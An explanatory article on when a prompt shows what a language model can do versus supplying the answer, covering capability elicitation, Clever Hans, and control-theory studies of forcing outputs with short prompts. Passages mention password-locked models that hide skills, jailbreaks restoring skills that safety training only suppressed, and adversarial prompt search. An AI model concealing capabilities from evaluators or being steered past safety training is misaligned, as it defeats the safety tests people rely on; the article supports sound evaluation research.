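# Prompt reachability and prompts that supply the answer: when a prompt shows what a language model can do

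## Prompts, frozen models and the question of what a model can do

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. A program around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. People get a model to translate, write code or do arithmetic by choosing the text it has to continue. Here, a prompt means everything they put into the input except the problem itself, which can include instructions, worked examples, hints or a string found by automatic search.

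The same model may fail a problem under one prompt and solve it under a differently worded one, so researchers tend to credit a model with an ability once they have found some prompt that brings it out. But a prompt can also contain all or much of the solution, in which case whoever wrote it deserves at least part of the credit for the success.

### From prompt to output

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Common English words are usually one token each, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256 and OpenAI's GPT-4o has 200,019.

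Jurafsky and Martin illustrate next-token prediction with the text "So long and thanks for" and a pretend vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a raw score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A standard formula called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the output here is "all". The program adds "all" to the text and the network computes new probabilities, with "the" now the most likely at 77%.

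With greedy decoding, the same model and prompt always produce the same text. That text tends to be dull and repetitive, so most systems sample instead, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Under sampling, a prompt has a success rate rather than a single result.

Answering questions works the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions followed by answers.

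The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, which Meta set using more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Prompting does not change the weights. In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed and only the input can alter the model's behaviour. For example, the model uses the same weights to translate a sentence into French as it does to translate it into German. A frozen model often does better when the prompt includes a few solved examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input.

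*The Prompt Report* (2024) defines a hard prompt as one made only of tokens that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary, such as "Translate the following sentence into Hindi." The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Anyone with access to the model's internals can instead feed in vectors that match no token, and these make up a soft prompt. To find a soft prompt, researchers keep the model's weights frozen and adjust the vectors in small steps to lower the model's error.

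For example, in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of models, each consisting of an ordinary model and an expert made by training it further. They kept the ordinary model's weights frozen and fitted 256 vectors so that it would assign high probability to the expert's correct solutions. In 22 of 23 settings, across mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the expert's advantage. One frozen model went from fixing 24.9% of the software bugs in a standard test to 45.65%, slightly more than its expert. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues picked some of the prompts they report by their scores on the test problems themselves, but the effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

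### The "some prompt works" test

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe what they take to be the working view among practitioners, that a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably does X across the relevant problems. For a language model, the condition people vary most is the prompt, so on this view the model can do X if some prompt makes it do X reliably.

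The test includes the word "reliably" because a program that printed random tokens would also sometimes print a correct sum. This requirement makes the test stricter than checking whether an output is in the model's reachable set, which is the set of all outputs that some allowed prompt can produce from a given starting text.

Evaluators have good reason to like the test, because one failure under one wording proves little. Holtzman and Tan, in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that nearly every major ability people attribute to language models was first discovered through prompting. Their best example is written-out reasoning. Researchers found that models solved more problems when the prompt got them to produce intermediate steps, and later that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was enough to do this. An evaluator who had asked only for the answer would have concluded that the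 model couldn't solve those problems. Much smaller changes to a prompt can matter too. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

A single prompt can establish that a model can do something, but no number of failed prompts can establish that it can't, because an untried prompt might work. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ different hard prompts of just ten tokens.

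The deeper difficulty is that a prompt can supply the answer. If a model prints 57 when given the prompt "Work step by step. What is 23 + 34?", that is some evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin use a different prompt: "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" Printing 57 in response to this prompt is evidence only that the model can copy a number.

It might seem that reliability already rules the copying out. There are 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, and only 38 of those pairs add up to 57, so the order to print 57 fails on more than 99% of sums. But nothing in the test says that the prompt has to stay the same from one problem to the next. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from problems to inputs, and one such function writes the correct total into each prompt: "output 57" for this sum, "output 91" for 45 + 46. A model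 that follows instructions then gets all 8,100 right, and whoever wrote the prompts has done all the adding. (Harding and Sharadin themselves reject the test, partly because of cases like "output 57".)

Greenblatt and colleagues fix the test by allowing only a "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. They present this as an informal account, and it seems right but incomplete, because the test now depends mostly on what "effectively provide" means.

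### Cue, method, answer

A prompt may supply a cue, a method or an answer. A cue, such as the request to imitate a translator, gets the model to use a skill that training has already put into its weights. A skill that ordinary prompting doesn't show is latent, and bringing it out is elicitation. A method is a general procedure with no particular answer in it, such as adding the units, carrying one if they come to ten or more, then adding the tens. A prompt may supply an answer by stating it outright ("output 57") or by giving enough information to fix it ("the total is one more than 56").

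These differ by degree. The dictionary holds an answer for every word, but the model still has to find the right entry, which is a procedure of sorts. In addition, a table of all 8,100 totals is plainly a list of answers, while a table of the hundred one-digit sums, together with the rule for carrying, is a method. One could write tables of any size in between, and there is no obvious place to draw the line.

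Whether a prompt teaches a model something new or only reminds it of what it has learned depends on the model as well as the text. The rule for carrying may be only a reminder to a network trained on a thousand arithmetic textbooks, but it would have to be a lesson for one trained only on poetry. So we can't always tell what a prompt supplied by reading it. Solved examples, for instance, look like teaching but are closer to a cue. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve results, and they conclude that the main benefit of examples is to show the model what the task is and what form the output should take.

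Soft prompts are harder still, because nobody can read them. Zhang and colleagues looked up the word nearest to each of their prompt vectors in six models. For 84% to 100% of the vectors, it was the word the vector had started from, even though the vectors had moved a long way in five of the models. They then studied the effects of one mathematics prompt. On 100 problems kept out of training, it closed 86.8% of the gap between the frozen model's next-token probabilities and the expert's. It did so largely by making tokens such as "But", "Check" and the question mark more likely at points where the model would otherwise have continued. Written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

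Those vectors can't have stored the answers to problems that were not in their training data. Checking one's work seems like something the frozen model could already do, so the prompt may have been only a cue. But plain English prompts with the same intent did almost nothing, and 256 freely chosen vectors can hold much more than a reminder, so they may have supplied a method. The evidence fits both explanations about equally well. One of the 23 settings came closer to supplying the answer, because the frozen model also received the expert's predictions of where each software bug was.

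### Bits and surprisal

We can measure how much a prompt gives away in bits. Picking one option out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each answer halves the remaining options. Answering a four-option exam question therefore takes 2 bits, and a hint that rules out two of the options supplies 1 of them. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 holds at most about 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. With a code agreed in advance, one token could carry the answers to eight four-option questions. This is an upper limit, and a given token in a prompt may carry less information about the answers, or none.

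Real options are seldom equally likely, and surprisal accounts for this. The surprisal of an output is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. This is the number of bits needed to encode the output using the model's probabilities. In the "So long and thanks for" example, "all" at 44% has a surprisal of about 1.2 bits and "that" at 8% has about 3.6. Surprisals add up along a text because the probabilities multiply, so "all" followed by "the" has a total surprisal of about 1.6 bits. Training consists largely of adjusting the weights to reduce surprisal on real text.

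The drop in surprisal measures how much a prompt raises the probability of an answer. Suppose a weak model, given only the question 23 + 34, assigns "57" a probability of 1 in 1,024, which is a surprisal of 10 bits, and a prompt raises that probability to one half, which is 1 bit. The prompt has removed 9 bits of surprisal. If the prompt was "output 57", the person who wrote it supplied those bits. But "work step by step" would serve for any other sum and does nothing to single out 57, so with that prompt the bits must have come from the model's own computation.

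### Why the difference matters

Wrongly concluding that a model cannot do something can be dangerous, because developers and governments test models for skills such as helping with cyberattacks before deciding how to release them. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that an evaluator who fails to elicit such a skill could clear the way for a catastrophic deployment. Milder failures of this kind have already happened. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries many prompts for this reason. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have, although these techniques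 include using outside tools and picking the best of several responses, as well as prompting.

When a prompt supplies the answer, saying that the model can do the task credits it with the prompter's work. If a chemist gets a model to describe a dangerous synthesis by spelling out every difficult step in the prompt, the result is little evidence of what the model would do for someone who knows no chemistry. Similarly, if a benchmark score rises because the prompt now includes the solutions, a buyer who relies on that score will find that the model does worse on problems for which nobody has written hints.

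Failures also mean different things depending on what training left in the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues point to a growing body of work on methods that developers use to remove dangerous skills. Much of it finds that the methods only hide the skills, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safety training) can often bring them back. A model with a hidden skill and a model that never learned it may fail the same test in the same way. The right prompt can make the first model succeed, but a prompt for the second must supply what is missing, which the prompt's writer has to get from somewhere else.

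## Why producing the right output is not the same as having the skill

Harding and Sharadin call the "some prompt works" test the orthodox analysis. They use "the model" to mean only the network itself, and they count the prompt and the method of picking tokens as "background conditions."

The orthodox analysis correctly implies that UNIFORM, a program that prints random tokens, cannot add. If UNIFORM used Llama 3's vocabulary and each answer were a single token, an evaluator would have to go through all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers about sixteen times, on average, to see one correct answer, and no prompt would improve the odds.

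Dictated answers are a bigger problem for the orthodox analysis, because a program doesn't have to be a language model to repeat them. A program that prints whatever follows the word "output" would pass a test of addition if someone with a calculator prepared its inputs. "Look up the answer and dictate it" is a single prompting strategy, so it counts as a single background condition, and the analysis implies that the program can add. It also implies that the program can play chess like a grandmaster and translate Finnish if someone who can do those things prepares the inputs.

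Harding and Sharadin regard such successes as coincidences, in which the model does something else that happens to give the right answer. They compare the model to Kevin, a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because the forgeries in front of him happen to be in worse condition. BERT, an early language model from Google, did something similar on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It scored well largely by following three crude rules, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It scored worse when researchers tested it on examples they had written on which the rules failed.

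*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise argues that high accuracy doesn't establish grammatical competence unless researchers have ruled out shallow shortcuts. It adds that low accuracy can mislead too. Models' answers to direct questions about grammar don't match the probabilities they assign to the sentences themselves, which suggests that the form of the question interferes with their answers.

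### What it would mean for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X when there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds if it tries to do X. They use "tries" in a fairly minimal sense: a model tries to add if adding explains its output better than some other activity, such as copying or guessing, would.

They test for this by changing the input. The output should change when the problem changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when only the wording changes. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, though the new answer need not be correct, since a model can try and fail. It should still answer 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

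Under the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model still prints 57 when one of the numbers to be added changes from 23 to 24, so it isn't trying to add. To check whether it is copying the number from the instruction, the evaluator can change the 57 there to 62 and see whether the model prints 62. Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators discard every output that wasn't an attempt and count successes among the rest. They warn that the result is weaker evidence when few outputs remain.

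On this view, a model that refuses to write hate speech until someone finds a jailbreak had the ability all along, and its safety training only made it try less often. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples in a prompt get a model to try the right task, while asking for written-out reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

The test catches dictated answers only if the evaluator changes the problem inside the finished prompt and leaves the rest alone, as Harding and Sharadin do in their examples. Suppose the evaluator changes 23 to 24 but lets the prompt writer prepare a fresh prompt. The writer looks up the new total and writes "output 58", and the model prints 58. When the evaluator rewords the question, the model prints 58 again. It now seems to be trying to add, and it succeeds on every sum.

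Even then, a prompt containing a table of all 8,100 totals passes. Changing 23 to 24 makes the model read a different line of the table, but rewording the question doesn't. Harding and Sharadin might accept this result, because they say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. But Kevin would be relying on his own memory, while the model relies on a table in the prompt.

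They also acknowledge that in translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator has no irrelevant detail to vary. They suggest looking inside the network when two activities always give the same outputs, because no test of behaviour can tell them apart.

A harder case is a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could get it to try to write any. Perhaps it would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, in which a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to touch one.

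Harding and Sharadin say they could repair the account by holding that someone can do X if some action is practically available to them and, if they tried to perform it, they would do X. This handles the red sweets, provided that choosing one isn't available to the man. For language models, though, it seems to let copying count again. Printing 57 is available to any model that follows instructions, and a model that tried to print 57 would thereby print the sum of 23 and 34.

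Schwarz, in *An argument against conditional accounts of ability*, objects to any definition of ability by what would happen if someone tried. In one example, ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, and you can block only one shaft against the rising water. You don't know where they are, but you would block A because you like the letter, and they happen to be in A. Bob would block B. The simplest "if you tried" account implies that you can save the miners and Bob can't, but Schwarz thinks this isn't true in any useful sense of "can".

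The equivalent for language models is two models that lack the knowledge to answer a set of yes-or-no questions, where one always answers "yes" and the other always answers "no". If 80% of the correct answers are "yes", the first model scores 80% and appears to have that knowledge. Harding and Sharadin's version handles this case better than the simple version, because a model that always answers "yes" doesn't change its answer when the question changes, so it doesn't count as trying.

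### One prompt for every problem

What goes wrong with dictated answers is easiest to see in symbols. Write M(p, x) for what the model prints when given prompt p and problem x, and f(x) for the correct answer. To say that every correct answer is reachable is to say:

For every x, there is a p such that M(p, x) = f(x).

To say that the model has the skill, we need at least:

There is a p such that, for every x, M(p, x) = f(x).

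The first statement doesn't imply the second, just as a hotel can have a key for every door without having a master key. (In practice "every x" has to become "nearly every x", since skilled people and models make mistakes.)

Two-digit sums have 179 possible totals, from 20 to 198. The 179 prompts from "output 20" to "output 198" supply the answer to all 8,100 problems, so the first statement is true of any model that follows instructions. None of these prompts comes close to satisfying the second, since even the best, "output 109", is right for only 90 of the 8,100 sums, or 1.1%. To do better, somebody has to choose the prompt for each sum, and choosing correctly requires knowing the total.

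People can be in a similar position. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number as easily as any other, so she can open the safe in one sense, which Schwarz calls an effective ability. She lacks the transparent ability, because she doesn't know which of the things she can do would open it. She is missing information rather than skill. Anyone who can turn a dial has the effective ability to open every combination lock in the world, which is true but trivial, and the copying program can add in roughly the same sense.

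A single prompt that works for every problem still does not show that the model has the skill. That prompt could contain the table of 8,100 totals, which would take tens of thousands of tokens and fit into the input of many current models. The model would then only have to find the right line. A prompt can also contain a program for adding, which the model only has to carry out. Both prompts satisfy the second statement, but whoever wrote the table did the adding, and whoever wrote the program worked out how to add.

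Testing with larger numbers helps show whether a prompt contains a table of answers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and adding a digit to both numbers makes the table about a hundred times longer, while the rule for carrying stays the same length. If a short prompt works for numbers of any length, it can't be a list of answers. It may still contain a method, in which case the evaluator has shown that the model can follow written instructions for adding. The evaluator has to remove those instructions to find out whether the model needs them.

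We also have to decide which problems "every problem" covers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the example of asking someone whether 432,150 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than one and itself. People find this question very hard for large numbers in general but very easy for large numbers that end in 0. A correct answer doesn't tell us which of these problems the person can solve. Likewise, a prompt that works on a thousand problems may work because of something they all happen to share.

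### The waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson has also suggested a way to tell whether a system or the person labelling its states is doing the computing. He was replying to an argument by the philosopher John Searle and others that any sufficiently complicated physical system can count as computing anything. Physics takes each starting state of the water in Niagara Falls to some final state. If we label the starting states as chess positions and the final states as good moves in those positions, then the waterfall plays chess. Searle concluded that computation by itself can't have meaning, since its meaning depends on who does the labelling.

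In 2011, Aaronson considered what it would take to get a chess move out of the waterfall. One procedure would have to turn the board position into a state of the water, and another would have to turn the water's final state back into a move. The water's behavior has nothing to do with chess, so these procedures would almost certainly have to find a good move by themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't use it and needs about as much time and memory. He has no proof, but it is hard to see how the waterfall could help.

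When a prompt dictates the answer, the prompt writer has solved the problem and the model only repeats the solution. One way to test whether the model contributes anything is to compare the work needed to get the answers with and without it, counting the work of writing the prompts and interpreting the outputs. If the model saves a lot of work, it must be contributing something.

Someone who writes "output 57" already has the answer, so removing the model saves effort. Someone who writes "work step by step" hasn't worked out any particular sum, and without the model there are no answers. The table is a less clear case because writing it takes 8,100 additions but using it takes none, which is very little addition per question if people ask a million questions. The model with the table should be compared with the table alone, since a person could read the answers from it without a model.

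The test works in only one direction. A person with a calculator saves nothing by consulting a model that adds perfectly, so the lack of a saving doesn't show that the model can't add. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, ran into a related difficulty when they tried to identify the hardest problems that computers can solve quickly. They counted a problem among the hardest if every other quickly solvable problem could be translated into it. But if the translator can solve these problems quickly, it can find the answer without using the target problem, so every problem qualifies. One standard remedy is to allow the translator so little memory that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone.

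With prompts, a natural way to keep the translator weak is to use a template, a fixed text with a gap for the problem. Pasting "23 + 34" into the gap requires no arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin note that most prompting strategies already work this way. The same template is used for every problem, so it also meets the earlier requirement, although it can still contain a table.

To show that a model can solve a problem, a prompt has to present the problem in its original form. Aaronson points out that factoring would be trivial if people wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors. Similarly, someone who reads a word problem about apples and prompts the model with "23 + 34" has already done the part that the school exercise is meant to test.

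### Clever Hans and prompts from people who don't know the answer

People can also give an answer away without realising it. In Berlin in 1904, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten showed the public a horse, Clever Hans, that answered questions by tapping its hoof. It seemed able to add, spell and name the day of the week for a given date. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained how the horse got its answers.

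In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the ear of the horse Hans, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked for the total. Neither man knew the other's number, and Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each sum immediately afterwards, this time knowing the total, he got 29 right. In another test, Hans had to read a number from a card. He was right in 8% of 49 trials in which nobody present could see the card, and in 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number.

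Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse or an unfamiliar set-up. Hans's correct answers matched what people near him knew. Hans spelled words by tapping out the position of each letter in a table, and when Pfungst knew the positions of only "a" and "s", those were the only letters Hans got right. On dates, Hans was right 4 times out of 14, and his keeper, who had been standing nearby, knew those four answers.

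Hans's impressive skill was reading his questioners' small movements. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without meaning to, and he stopped. In tests with large blinders on, he got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he certainly couldn't.

Someone chatting with a model can easily do what von Osten did. If they ask "Are you sure?" only when the model's answer is wrong, and stop when it is right, they supply information about the answer without stating it. An automatic search that tries prompts until the output matches an answer key does the same thing on a much larger scale.

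As a precaution, evaluators can have prompts written by people who don't know the answers. To copy Pfungst's method fully, they would alternate these with prompts from people who do. If the model succeeds only with prompts from people who know the answers, the answers are probably coming from the prompts.

A prompt writer who hasn't been told the answer to an easy problem can still supply it, because anyone who sees 23 + 34 can work it out. Pfungst avoided this by making sure that neither man knew both numbers. With a model, it is simpler to fix the prompt before choosing the problems, which is the idea behind testing on held-out problems. Neither precaution prevents the writer from supplying a method, because someone can explain how to carry without knowing which sums will be asked.

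### The case for judging the model and the prompt together

Many people have no reason to care what a model can do by itself, because they always use it with a prompt, often one that somebody else wrote. We don't usually say that an accountant who needs a spreadsheet can't do the accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Harding and Sharadin accept that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware by using a model even if the model itself can't create it.

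They also think the boundary of the model is largely a matter of convention, and that it makes sense to count any feature of the set-up that stays fixed in every evaluation as part of the model. This seems right for many products. If a company sells a tax assistant with forty pages of tax rules permanently in its prompt, and it reliably gets people's taxes right, then the product can do taxes, and customers don't need to know how much of that ability comes from the prompt.

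On this view, a model with the table of totals can add two-digit numbers, which is sensible. But a model paired with "output 57" still can't, because it gets only 38 of the 8,100 sums right. To get them all right by dictation, we have to count the person who keeps rewriting the prompt as part of the system, and that person could already add.

The view is strongest for misuse, because the harm to a victim is the same whether the crucial knowledge was in the model's weights or in the prompt. An expert can write a prompt once and post it online, and thousands of people with no expertise can paste it in. In Schwarz's terms, they could always have typed that text, but now they know which text to type.

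It does matter what those people could have done without the model. If the posted prompt is a complete manual, the manual may be nearly as dangerous by itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), about an early programming model called Codex, treats this question separately from whether a model is capable of a task. It counts a model as capable if prompting or a little further training can get it to do the task, provided the technique "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". To assess misuse, it compares Codex with the tools attackers already had. Codex was worse at finding security flaws than even rudimentary scanning software, and the paper concluded that it gave attackers no particular advantage, with one possible exception. That comparison is still the right one to make, although models have improved so much since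 then that the finding is obsolete.

Judging the model and prompt as a pair is enough for someone deciding whether to buy a product with a fixed prompt, or whether a model is safe to release when a certain prompt is already public. It doesn't show how the model will behave with another prompt, or on problems the prompt's author didn't foresee. It also gives little help to a developer who has tried to remove a dangerous skill from the weights. The removal may have worked if the model needs a full manual to do the task, but it has failed if one line of encouragement is enough, and judging the pair might give both cases the same score.

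## Control theory applied to prompts: which outputs can be forced

If a model follows instructions, every two-digit sum has a prompt that makes the model print the right total, although whoever writes the prompt may have to do the adding. It is less clear whether a short string of tokens can make a model print any word, even one it would almost never choose, or whether some outputs are unreachable with any prompt. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have used control theory, the branch of engineering used to design cruise control and autopilots, to study this question.

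### States, control inputs and reachable sets

Control theorists describe a system by its state, which changes over time, and a control input, which influences those changes. For a car on cruise control, the state is the speed and the control input is the throttle. The reachable set contains every state that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting state. A stopped car might be able to reach any speed up to 50 km/h within five seconds, but not 200 km/h. A system is controllable if inputs can move it from any state to any other.

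In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) apply these terms to language models. The state is all the text so far. At each step either the controller or the model adds a token, so the text only grows. This is unusual in engineering, where the state of an aircraft, for example, is a fixed-length list of numbers that the pilot and the laws of physics change at the same time. The definition of a reachable set still applies to both kinds of system.

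Their set-up has a text, x₀, that the controller can't alter, and a prompt, u, that goes in front of it. *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs*, a blog post about the project, gives the motive. People who build software around a language model control only part of what it reads, because users and other programs supply the rest. They want to know whether a prompt of at most k tokens is enough to get a particular output.

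Let M(u, x₀) be the text that the model prints after reading u and x₀, with greedy decoding. The reachable output set for prompts of at most k tokens is then:

Rᵏ(x₀) = { y : M(u, x₀) = y for some prompt u of at most k tokens }

A model would be fully controllable if, with no limit on k, every possible sequence of tokens were in the reachable set of every x₀. Nobody can check that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a statistical version. They take a collection of pairs, each with a fixed text x₀ and a target y, and call the model k–ε controllable on that collection if:

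Pr[ y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

For example, if prompts of up to ten tokens can force the target in 97% of the pairs, the model is k–ε controllable with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

Bhargava and colleagues require the model itself to generate the target output, immediately after the fixed text. Otherwise the controller, which can add tokens to the text, could type the target itself. The prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57" still counts, because the model prints the 57. The definition also allows a different prompt for each pair of fixed text and target, written by someone who knows the target.

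### A limit on a single attention layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens' vectors through a stack of layers. Tokens influence one another through attention. At each position, an attention layer outputs a weighted average of vectors it computes from the tokens. A token gets more weight at position i if its key, a vector computed from the token, lines up with the query, a vector computed from position i.

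Bhargava and colleagues worked out how far a prompt can shift this average. Suppose the layer outputs the vector Yᵢ at position i when it receives only the fixed text, and the controller wants Tᵢ instead. We can split Yᵢ into a part that points along Tᵢ and a part at right angles to it, Yᵢ⊥, which the prompt would have to cancel. According to their theorem, no prompt of k tokens can produce the target if, at any position i:

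‖Yᵢ⊥‖ > k γᵢ, where γᵢ = (e^α / gᵢ) σ_v M_u

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The quantity γᵢ limits how much each prompt token can contribute to the cancelling, and it has two factors:

- σ_v M_u is the length of the longest vector that a prompt token can add to the average. M_u is the maximum length of the token's own vector, and σ_v is the most by which the layer can stretch it.
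- e^α / gᵢ is the greatest weight that one prompt token can have relative to the whole fixed text. Here gᵢ is the total weight of the fixed text's tokens before the layer scales all the weights to add up to one, and e^α is a ceiling on the unscaled weight of a single prompt token.

The exponent is α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key. M_x is the length of the longest vector in the fixed text, σ_q and σ_key are the largest factors by which the layer can stretch a vector when it computes queries and keys, respectively, and d_key is the number of entries in a key.

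In a small example with two-entry vectors, the layer outputs (3, 4) without a prompt, and the target is (5, 0). The part of (3, 4) at right angles to the target has length 4. If γ is 0.5, seven tokens can cancel at most 3.5 of that length, so no prompt of seven tokens or fewer can reach the target. With eight tokens the limit is 4, so the theorem no longer rules the target out, but it doesn't guarantee that eight are enough.

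The limit grows in proportion to k because it is proportional to D, the prompt's total unscaled weight, and each of the k prompt tokens adds at most e^α to D. Adding the prompt multiplies the fixed text's contribution by g/(g + D), and the prompt contributes a vector of length at most σ_v M_u × D/(g + D). This vector can cancel the unwanted part of the fixed text's contribution only if it is at least as long as that part after scaling. The shared denominator g + D drops out, which leaves the condition ‖Y⊥‖ ≤ σ_v M_u × D/g.

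The limit can be far too high. Bhargava and colleagues point out that α is calculated as if the prompt's keys lined up as well as possible with the queries, which they may never do. Because α is an exponent, overestimating it by 5 makes the limit about 150 times too high.

The theorem also covers only one attention layer, whereas a whole model does other calculations between attention layers. From the second layer on, the prompt has already changed the vectors of the fixed text, so there is no longer a fixed Yᵢ to cancel. A model's final output is a token rather than a vector, and many different vectors lead to the same token. Bhargava and colleagues describe extending the theorem to several layers as an open problem.

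The calculations around attention can change which outputs are possible. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask whether a network can produce every possible output vector if someone chooses all the input vectors freely. They prove that attention by itself often can't. But GPT-style models rescale the vectors to a standard size before each attention step and add the original vectors back afterwards. With those two steps, every output vector has some input that produces it. Rescaling keeps the attention step's contribution within fixed limits, so there is always a choice of original vectors that makes the sum equal the target output.

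This doesn't contradict the single-layer theorem, which holds part of the input fixed and limits the size of the rest. That theorem also concerns freely chosen vectors, whereas real tokens correspond to only a finite set of vectors. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their proof doesn't guarantee that finding the right input is computationally feasible.

### Forcing the next token

Bhargava and colleagues tested whole models by searching for prompts that would make them output a chosen token when combined with a fixed text from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used three models from 2023, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which have roughly 7, 40 and 7 billion weights. For prompts of up to three tokens, their program built the prompt backwards, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the best token. For prompts of four, six, eight or ten tokens, it started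 with random tokens and ran 34 rounds, each time testing 768 single-token changes and keeping the one that made the target token most likely.

This is how often they found a prompt of at most ten tokens that made the target the model's first choice:

| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in Wikipedia | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| Each of the model's own 75 likeliest tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
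| A token drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.43% | not tested | not tested |

The first test used 5,000 fixed texts of 8 to 32 tokens for the two smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The second used 25 texts for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b, with 75 targets for each text.

The first two results are less surprising than they seem, because a decent model often already ranks the token that actually came next highly, and 75 tokens are only about 0.1% of Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536. The random targets are a harder test, and the program still forced 286 out of 616. Those 286 included some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary, which became the model's most likely next token after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

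A target's original rank poorly predicted the length of prompt it needed. Among the random targets that the program forced, those near the bottom of the model's list needed about as many tokens as those near the top. Surprisal was not a much better predictor, although targets with very low surprisal never needed a long prompt. In the first two tests, each extra prompt token reduced the share of failures by a roughly constant proportion. Bhargava and colleagues don't know whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

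The paper acknowledges that its experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set, so calling the other 330 random targets "unreachable", as it does at one point, is too strong. A better search might reach some of them. For one-token prompts, the program tried every possibility, so a failure there is conclusive. For ten-token prompts, it tested about 26,000 candidates out of roughly 10⁴⁸.

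It is sometimes possible to prove that no prompt can make a given token the model's top choice. In its last step, a model compares its final vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the best match gets the highest score. If a token's stored vector lies inside the shape formed by the others, some other token may score higher for every input. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed a method that determines with certainty whether any given token can ever score highest. They found tokens that never can in 13 of the 150 models they examined. All 13 were translation systems, and the seven language models had no such tokens.

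Those models were older and did not include Falcon, but the result suggests that this obstacle explains few of Falcon's 330 failures. A token that passes the check can still be unreachable, because there may be no prompt that produces the final vector required to output it.

Bhargava and colleagues present their attention theorem as an upper bound to complement the lower bound from the searches. But the lower bound concerns tokens from a whole model and the upper bound concerns vectors from a single layer, so improving both wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

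Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of more than one token for later work, along with models that reason in writing before they answer. Longer outputs must be harder to force in general, because greedy decoding produces only one output per prompt. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are 65,536 times as many eleven-token outputs as ten-token prompts, so prompts of up to ten tokens can force at most about one in 65,536 of those outputs, however good the search is.

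### Do forced tokens reveal untapped capabilities?

The experiments by Bhargava and colleagues don't support their claim that the ability to control even the least likely tokens "illuminates untapped capabilities within LLMs", at least if a capability means something like a skill.

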